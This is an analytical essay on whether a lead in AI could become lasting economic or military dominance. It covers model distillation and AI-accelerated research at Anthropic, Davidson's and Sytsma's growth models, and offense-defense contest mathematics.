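Engineers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out. Even if they take no documents, they remember which approaches failed and how their team got a difficult training run to work. This knowledge is hard to write down and just as hard for a former employer to protect.

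A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which developers call distillation. The rival sends many questions to the leader's model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It gets much of the skill without working out how the leader produced it. According to ChinaTalk, learning from American models is the main reason the Chinese lag is not longer. The leader can respond by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much each customer can ask, or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. The leader's sales pay for its chips, and Christiano thought a company could not do without that income, but the same sales also expose its models to copying.

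Rivals can't use distillation to copy a model that its developer keeps to itself. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that the Georgetown University research center held in July 2025, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. During that period, the model speeds up the leader's research, while rivals can't train on its answers and would have to steal it to get the same benefit.

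Someone who steals a model's parameters gets all of its capabilities at once. In the debate over Kokotajlo's argument, one reader doubted that a thief would benefit much, because learning to use stolen code as well as its makers could take longer than the lead would last. Another thought that AI tools would speed up this learning too. The first reader's objection is more convincing for research code than for a finished model, which a thief with enough chips could run almost immediately. If the model can do AI research, the thief also gains part of the leader's research capacity and can use it to develop the next model.

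Secrecy has a poor record over long periods. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project's secrets would be easier to protect than a whole economy's, and that they would only have to be kept for months or a few years.

At least one AI company has begun to withhold details of how it speeds up its research. In November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of development at Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. Anthropic removed details from the report before publication, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

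So far, the leading companies have stayed close in capability despite their secrecy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March the top company, Anthropic, was 22 points ahead of the fourth, OpenAI, on Arena, a site where people vote on which model gives the better answer. With that gap, people would prefer Anthropic's answers to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. These votes show that the products were similar, but they are weak evidence about the companies' research methods or unreleased models.

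The lag of open-weight models gives a rough test of Kokotajlo's correction. If faster progress automatically shortened leads, this lag should have fallen as the field sped up. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend in capabilities to early 2024. Yet Epoch's average for the lag has risen slightly since late 2025. Such averages are too coarse to settle the question, but they fit a roughly fixed lag better than a shrinking one. If the lag has stayed fixed while progress has sped up, the leader's advantage in capability has grown.

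### AI research by AI in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, and that this was speeding up its work. It also said that Anthropic had not reached fully autonomous development, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, and might never reach it.

More code does not automatically mean faster research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's Claude models wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would be finished only twice as fast.

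In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and rated 26% of the work in August at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

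The index measures the share of work that AI leads, which can rise much faster than the speed of progress does. In May, Todd concluded that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. As of September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace.

METR's November report superseded that finding. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main figures. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. It found that growth in computing power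 did not explain the change. Researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants.

This is the strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate general improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

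Employees' impressions are less reliable. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, far more than the measured speed-up of the company as a whole. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier risk report by Anthropic, had already warned that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

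### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A company can double its pace of progress without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Acceleration sustains itself only if better models speed up research enough that each improvement arrives faster than the last, even with no growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the field is to this point.

They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this return at 1. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which they estimate from the effect of extra computing power on Epoch's index. When efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7,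 the index rises by about 6.5 points. The third is the rise in research productivity for each extra point on the index, which must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

There is almost no direct data on this last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

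The result depends on several uncertain inputs. In a July note from METR (2026), two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point also seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years may understate the present figure. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that it found them increasingly useful.

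AI progress might also speed up in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Much of the work of improving AI consists of such tasks, so AI could speed up its own progress in those fields while abilities that are harder to check improved slowly. A leader might then pull far ahead in writing software but gain much less in running a factory or planning a military campaign.

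Doubling the pace of progress can change a lead a great deal even if the speedup doesn't sustain itself, depending on which developers speed up. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and then doubles its pace. The table shows how long the follower would need, one year later, to reach the leader's level at that point.

| When the follower doubles its own pace | Time it needs to catch up, after a year |
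|---|---|
| Never | 16 months |
| Four months after the leader | 4 months |
| At the same moment as the leader | 2 months |

If only the leader doubles its pace, it makes 24 months of progress in a year, measured at the old pace, while the follower makes 12, so a four-month lead grows to 16 months. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower needs only two months to cover it instead of four. This is Kokotajlo's correction on a smaller scale.

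The leading American companies are probably closer to the last two rows, since OpenAI is also putting far more computing power into AI-assisted research. Chinese developers can copy the use of AI agents for research, but they have fewer chips to run them on. If research comes to depend on running very large numbers of agents, the American lead over China could grow even if no method stays secret for long.

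## Whether a head start can become lasting economic dominance

If the leading country's AI research does speed up, the country could become dominant by growing its economy until rival economies hardly matter, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this route. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

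### The case for outgrowing everyone

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when they grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on AI systems and robots, which would serve as additional workers and produce more output to reinvest. Larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones, and growth rates would keep rising.

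Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, the rival needs 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If the rival is still 14 years behind when output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will be 128 times as large as the rival's, which is more than 99% of the two countries' combined output.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. According to a technical note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, a large takeoff is possible in principle because output can be spent on machines that produce more output. But its size would also depend on how much countries invest, how fast the machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

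### Why the leader would need half of world output

The two countries in this example don't trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade with one another and grow as a single economy three times its size. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He doubts that the United States could raise its share from a quarter by bargaining, because without a deal its share would shrink toward zero, so it could hardly insist on terms that favored it.

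A lead in AI might raise a country's share of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. Davidson calculates that if the United States' output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, it would produce about 70% of the world total. The same gain would give China two thirds. Britain is a loose precedent, because the period begins some 250 years before the Industrial Revolution and Britain still had less than a tenth of world output in 1900.

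An alliance could start with a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, but without Australia the total would fall to 49%.

The members would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its economy from splitting off. His answer is more convincing for a single country than for a bloc that would lose its majority if any member left.

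Separation would be expensive too, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a deal that protected its position.

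This reasoning depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the other countries, which keep ASML and most of the world's factories, lose only a third of theirs. The leader's share drops to 43%. By Davidson's argument, the others would then outgrow it.

### Copying

Davidson thought the strongest objection was that rivals can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can imitate it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Even the graph OpenAI published when it presented its reasoning model o1, which showed how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can also buy chips, phones and robots and take them apart. China has plenty of people who could do this work.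 According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones.

The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AI labor is most valuable when combined with factories, human workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems directing workers in German factories to build robots. Those robots, and the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

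Each such deal would benefit buyer and seller, but the rest of the buyer's country would also learn something about the technology. The seller has no reason to see that as a drawback. The American government would therefore have to block sales that made American companies richer, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies for the sake of dominance.

Davidson concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He was unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thought the most likely case was that a coalition of the United States and its allies would extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup and ran the government with obedient AI might also do it.

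Countries without much industry would have less to bargain with than Germany. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the 193 countries with no frontier AI developer to tax and regulate face the greatest economic and security risks. Germany is one of them, but it has factories that the leader would want to use.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo thought Davidson overrated copying, and he applied his own 2019 point about leaks and spying to products too. He argued that if the leader's economy moved a hundred times as fast as today's, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart, understand it and set up their own production, and their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. He also expected spying to become harder once AI systems did the secret work and few people knew how it was done.

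Davidson asked why invention should speed up more than copying, when a copier starts with useful clues. Kokotajlo was thinking of followers whose human engineers would try to copy the work of a superintelligent system, while Davidson assumed that followers would have capable AI too, either their own or bought from the leader. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up nearly as much as invention if both sides had equally good AI. But he thought even a six-month lag could matter enormously. Using *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, he estimated that a project six months behind during an intelligence explosion might do research at about a hundredth of the leader's speed. He called the scenario itself an extremely unconfident guess.

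In 2026 the followers look more like those in Davidson's version than those in Kokotajlo's, because they have capable models of their own and can buy access to the leaders' models. Kokotajlo's version would become more likely if the leader kept its best systems to itself just as progress accelerated sharply.

They also disagreed about what would happen after software progress leveled off. Followers would then catch up in AI, so the leader would need to control most of the world's useful machinery by then. In Davidson's example, a company owns $1 trillion of physical capital, the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, and a rival will match the company's AI in nine months. The company's capital would need to double about nine times, or once a month, to exceed the rest of the world's by then. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, and at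 that rate the company would need nearly nine years. He later found monthly doublings more plausible, because AI could improve a great deal before the company lost its lead, but he still thought they probably wouldn't happen.

Kokotajlo expected machines to multiply much faster. He gave a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent systems could design and build something like self-replicating nanobots within three months. He also thought the leader could get around an uncooperative supplier such as ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff. Davidson answered that ASML keeps much of its knowledge offline and in people's heads, so replacing it would take many months. ASML could meanwhile wait for the follower's AI to catch up and sell to the follower instead.

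A leader that outgrew the world could still lose its position once technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson suggests it could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after its rivals had equally good technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything.

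### RAND's equations

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American policy research institute RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models mathematically when an economic lead reinforces itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an initial lead that feedback within the economy keeps widening until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The definition concerns resources and, like Bostrom's, leaves out the leader's intentions.

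The model has one leader and one follower. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (*x*, how productive their AI is), deployment (*z*, how widely they use it), hardware (*h*) and income (*y*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

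With the three feedback terms numbered for simplicity, the equations are:

- Yearly change in *x* = φ + λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- Yearly change in *z* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × (the excess of *z* over *h*, if any)
- Yearly change in *h* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the head start. It stands for outside advantages such as better research institutions or lighter regulation, and it fades after a set period.

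The λ terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative value means the gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, so the technology gap grows faster the wider it gets.

The other terms link the gaps. β measures how much a developer learns from using its AI. A developer learns only from AI that is running, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. ρ measures the extent to which better AI leads to wider use. τ slows deployment when it gets ahead of the available hardware, and μ measures how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware.

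If investors respond quickly and hardware is plentiful, *y* equals *x* + *z*. A leader whose AI is twice as good and used 1.5 times as widely then has three times the follower's income. If investment responds slowly, the same lead at first gives it only about 2.2 times the income, because the extra factories and equipment take time to build.

### When the gaps close or widen

Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than β × ρ. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. A leader that starts with twice its rival's technology and deployment has about 1.4 times as much of each as its rival after seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, so the same leader has four times as much of each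 as its rival after seven years.

In the second case, the leader pulls ahead even though its technology leaks to the follower. Wider use gives the leader data and experience that improve its AI, and the improvement leads to still wider use. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

A shortage of hardware stops the flywheel but can start another loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. With fast investment and a negative λ₁, this loop widens the gaps if β × μ is greater than λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ). Suppose λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma equates with spending an extra 10% of national output on AI infrastructure each year, any β above 0.2 is enough. If μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, nearly four times the highest value he considered. At those rates of decay, the loop widens the gaps only if the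 leader invests on a near-wartime scale.

If λ₁ is positive, the gaps widen for every combination of the other values that Sytsma allowed.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the length of the head start and the speed of investment at random from wide ranges.

| Head start | Runs in which the gaps closed | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
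|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gaps closed. This is largely because, in the equations, the head start sets the initial size of the gaps, while the feedback terms determine whether they grow. In reality, a long lead might also change the feedback, for example by giving the leader time to buy up the world's chip supply.

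The leads didn't have to start large. With an average yearly advantage, three months put the leader only about 13% ahead, before counting feedback and the gradual fade. If that gap doubles three times on the logarithmic scale, the leader has 2.7 times as much as the follower, and after six doublings it has about 3,000 times as much. Small differences in feedback can therefore lead to very different results over 20 years. In the runs where the gaps widened without reaching a hundredfold, the leader ended with an average of only 1.3 times the follower's income.

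To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an earlier RAND study, used a model to compare economies that use autonomous AI agents with economies that use AI only as a tool. The agent economies grew at least 25 points a year faster only when agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. The study's main estimate was a 3.8-point advantage, which would roughly double an economy's relative size in 20 years.

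Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ₁). Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove only two because a shortage of hardware usually limited wider use. According to a short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, runs without self-reinforcing technology took a median of about 14.5 years, compared with 10 years for the rest, and some of the fastest took only three.

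### Why the shares are not probabilities

These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they don't show that a leader has about an even chance of becoming a hundred times as rich as its rival. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive, and in every one of those runs the gaps had to widen. The choice of range therefore produced most of the divergence. Sytsma presents the simulations as a way to find patterns under deep uncertainty, and says they are not a forecast.

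He based the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress would matter for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain out of the follower's reach. If only a tenth remained out of reach, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and 41% of the draws would be positive instead of 62%.

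Readers can reweight his results to match their own view of how likely self-reinforcing technology is. About 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. A 10% chance of self-reinforcing technology would therefore imply about a 13% chance of a hundredfold gap, and a 90% chance would imply about 70%.

Even these figures depend on guesses about the other terms. Sytsma had no data for β or ρ, so he drew each from 0 to 1. With β at the midpoint, 0.5, using AI twice as widely as its rival would by itself improve the leader's technology by 41% a year relative to the rival's. That seems a very strong effect, and a lower range for β would have produced fewer runs in which the gaps widened.

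Nobody has measured λ₁ directly. It could be negative even if AI speeds up AI research everywhere, provided that followers get the benefit soon enough. The steady lag of open-weight models does not prove that λ₁ is positive, because American chip restrictions could have produced the lag without any self-reinforcement. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use is spreading, how much AI income goes into hardware, and how much developers learn from deployment.

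### Late countermeasures

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after the leader had become five times as rich. Under one policy, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and made it harder for the leader to build infrastructure and learn from using its AI. Under the other, ecosystem containment, the follower tried to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table gives the share of runs in which the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

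| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. This result depends partly on the limit Sytsma set on the policy's strength. Even the strongest version lowered λ₁ by only 0.06, and λ₁ could be as high as 0.50, so the technology gap usually remained self-reinforcing. A follower that could interfere more with the leader's research would do better. The 92.8% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

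Acting earlier helped most when technology was self-reinforcing. In those runs, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the income gap was still small. In runs where technology was not self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about as well at somewhat larger gaps as at small ones, but weaker denial became less effective with delay.

A follower may not have the means to do any of this. In 2026 the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips. For denial to work as it does in the model, China would need similar control over something essential to American developers.

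### Limits of the model

The model has no third countries and no explicit trade between the leader and the follower, so it can't be used to test Davidson's claims about blocs that trade among themselves or suppliers that sell to whoever offers the best terms. It includes copying only through fixed rates of decay, which don't rise as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size.

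He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it reliably does what its operators want. When he relaxed the first assumption, he found that a decisive economic advantage remained possible, though its timing might change. He did not relax the second, so the model does not cover a leader that loses control of its AI.

Even a hundredfold income gap would not by itself give the leader control of its rival. The American economy is far more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to a government that has nuclear weapons. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become military or political dominance, which he thinks depends on institutions, deterrence and the leader's choices.

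## How a small edge turns into power: the offense-defense balance

North Korea can hold off a vastly richer country because making an invasion too dangerous costs much less than carrying one out safely. The value of a lead in AI also depends on how much attack costs relative to defense. A slight lead might be decisive if attack is relatively cheap, but even a large one may be useless if defense is.

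### Measuring the balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic article on the offense-defense balance in 1978. He described two ways attack can be easier than defense. Money spent on attack may achieve more than money spent on defense, or the side that moves first may gain an advantage. He argued that the easier attack is, the more threatened states feel and the more reason they have to attack before a rival does. Most later writers use "offense-defense balance" only for what each side gets for its money, and treat the advantage of moving first as a separate question.

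*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

A ratio like this holds only for a particular goal, kind of conflict and pair of opponents. An attacker might need three times the defender's resources to occupy a country but only a fraction of them to shut down its power grid. The same AI lead could therefore help a great deal with one goal and hardly at all with another.

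*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the ratio can also change with the total amount both sides spend. A wall along half of a border does little good because the attacker can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may stop the attack. Partly because of cost, France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, didn't cover the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, the war might have gone noticeably better for France.

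### Why growth can favor attack first and defense later

Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled this effect for a ground invasion. In their model, a border has ten points where an attacker might break through, and each point has room for at most one unit of troops. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points to capacity as it can.

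If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units, which is twice what the defender has there, and gets the other 0.8 through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, and the attacker can't break through anywhere.

They found the same pattern for zero days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. The table shows the results of both models when the two sides make equal efforts.

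| Effort by each side | Troops that break through | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the defender's effort is small, it leaves gaps, and extra resources at first help the attacker exploit them. As the defender's effort grows, it covers more of the points where an attack could succeed, until no gaps are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever an attack must get through at least one point to succeed, full coverage of a point stops an attack there, the defender can eventually cover every point, and the attacker can find gaps before then.

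Missile defense probably doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or two out of eight and 20 out of 80. The ship can't solve this by firing a huge number of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

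Progress in AI can move both sides along these curves even if neither spends more, because it lets them find more flaws and deploy more drones. In the software model, suppose the leader can find all ten flaws while the follower finds five. The leader can use the five that the follower missed. If both sides double their ability, the leader is still twice as strong, but the follower now finds all ten flaws and the leader has none left to use. A lead of the same relative size can therefore become harmless as both sides improve.

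The model has a fixed number of flaws, whereas real developers keep adding new ones. Defenders would benefit in the long run only if they found most flaws faster than new ones appeared. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimized tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

### What a 10% edge is worth

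Economists use contest success functions to turn each side's strength into its chance of winning. In a simple version, the stronger side wins with probability

r^m / (r^m + 1)

where *r* is its strength divided by the weaker side's, and *m* measures how sharply strength decides the outcome. When *m* is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which one side holds 110 tickets and the other holds 100. The side with 10% more tickets wins 52% of the time. The table shows how this changes as *m* grows.

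| *m* | Chance of winning with a 10% edge | Chance of winning with twice the strength | Strength needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 19 times the rival's |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 4.4 times |
| 8 | 68% | 99.6% | 1.45 times |
| 30 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1.1 times |

A small edge is decisive only where *m* is large. Even at *m* = 30, a leader with a 10% edge has a one-in-twenty chance of losing a war that might destroy it.

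The formula gives equally strong sides an even chance, so it leaves out the offense-defense balance. If an attacker needs *b* times the defender's strength for an even chance, the formula can use *r*/*b* in place of *r*. Armies traditionally assume that an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point of attack. With *b* = 3, an attacker that is 10% stronger wins 27% of the time at *m* = 1, but only about once in 3,000 attempts at *m* = 8. A small edge therefore gives an attacker almost no chance of winning when defense has a clear advantage and *m* is large.

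If attack has the advantage, being ahead may hardly matter. Suppose an attacker needs only half the defender's strength for an even chance of winning, so *b* is 0.5. At *m* = 8, an attacker that is 10% weaker than its target would still win 99% of the time. Either rival could then defeat the other by attacking, so the outcome would depend on who attacked first.

The strength in the formula also depends on troops, factories and geography, not just AI capability. Suppose an actor has twice its rival's AI capability, but this adds only 15% to its overall strength. At *m* = 8, its chance of winning is 75%, compared with 99.6% if its overall strength had doubled. A RAND analysis, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, suggests that AI could make large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons more cost-effective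 relative to a few sophisticated ones. A country with slightly worse AI but more factories might then have the stronger army.

### What makes strength decisive

The stronger side is more likely to win when a contest has many rounds. Suppose two sides each hold eight provinces and fight battles for one province at a time, until one side has none left. If the stronger side has a 10% edge and *m* = 1 in each battle, it wins each battle 52.4% of the time and has a 68% chance of ending up with everything. If each side starts with 30 provinces, that chance is 95%. These are the same odds as in a single contest where *m* equals the number of provinces each side has at the start, so starting with eight provinces is equivalent to *m* = 8.

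Winning this way takes time. The game lasts about 60 battles on average when each side has eight provinces, and about 560 when each has 30. A leader four months ahead could hardly fight 560 land battles before its rival caught up, but it might manage hundreds of rounds in software, provided each round actually left the rival weaker.

The spread of farming shows how an advantage can build up over many contests. Farming societies could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that, over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. But no single group of farmers came to rule the others, because the losers could copy the winning technology.

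Fewer rounds are needed if each victory makes the winner stronger, as when an army recruits from the territory it conquers. A single round may be enough if luck matters little, or if slightly more capability gives access to everything at once. For instance, a small improvement in a method for breaking a widely used code might take one side from reading none of an enemy's messages to reading all of them.

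A tiny share of the world's resources could also become most of its power if there were a sudden change in which resources matter. In the discussion on KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano gave the example of a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% after a drastic revaluation, perhaps because AI research has become far more important than anything else. He thought this was unlikely, and argued that better communication could make it even less likely, since others would have time to adjust to a gradual or expected change.

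Luck, poor information, and allies who join the weaker side all make strength less decisive. Nobody can yet estimate *m* for a war between advanced AI systems, because no such war has happened.

### Doing damage and taking control

An attacker that only wants to do damage may need to succeed just once. If defenders stop each attempt 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. An attacker could get these odds just by trying repeatedly, without being stronger than any of its targets.

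Control is much harder because the attacker has to succeed many times. Suppose it must defeat 20 independent centers of power, such as governments, armies and rival AI developers, and has a 90% chance against each. Its chance of defeating them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. To have an even chance overall, it would need about a 97% chance against each.

A small edge looks even weaker in this calculation. An attacker 10% stronger than each of the 20 centers has about one chance in 2,000 of defeating them all at *m* = 8. At *m* = 30, the same attacker wins a single contest 95% of the time but has only a 33% chance of winning all 20.

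The attacker's chance improves if it doesn't have to defeat everyone. A participant in the 2014 reading group argued that a project could dominate the world economy without outproducing half of it, and that controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be more than enough. If defeating any 18 of the 20 centers were enough, the attacker's chance would rise from 12% to 68%. But 18 would be enough only if the two survivors couldn't undo the attacker's victory, and a survivor with nuclear weapons might well be able to.

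A second attempt also helps the attacker. If it can try twice against each center, with an independent 90% chance of success each time, it has a 99% chance of defeating any given center and an 82% chance of defeating all 20. In practice, the first failure could alert the remaining centers and reduce the attacker's chances against them.

These calculations assume that defenses fail independently, but real defenses often share weaknesses. Correlation makes damage less likely and control more likely if average success rates stay the same. The table gives an example of each.

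| Goal | If outcomes are independent | If outcomes are correlated | Assumption behind the correlated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in 500 attempts | 99.3% | 50% | Half the time the defense is perfect, and otherwise 2% of attempts succeed |
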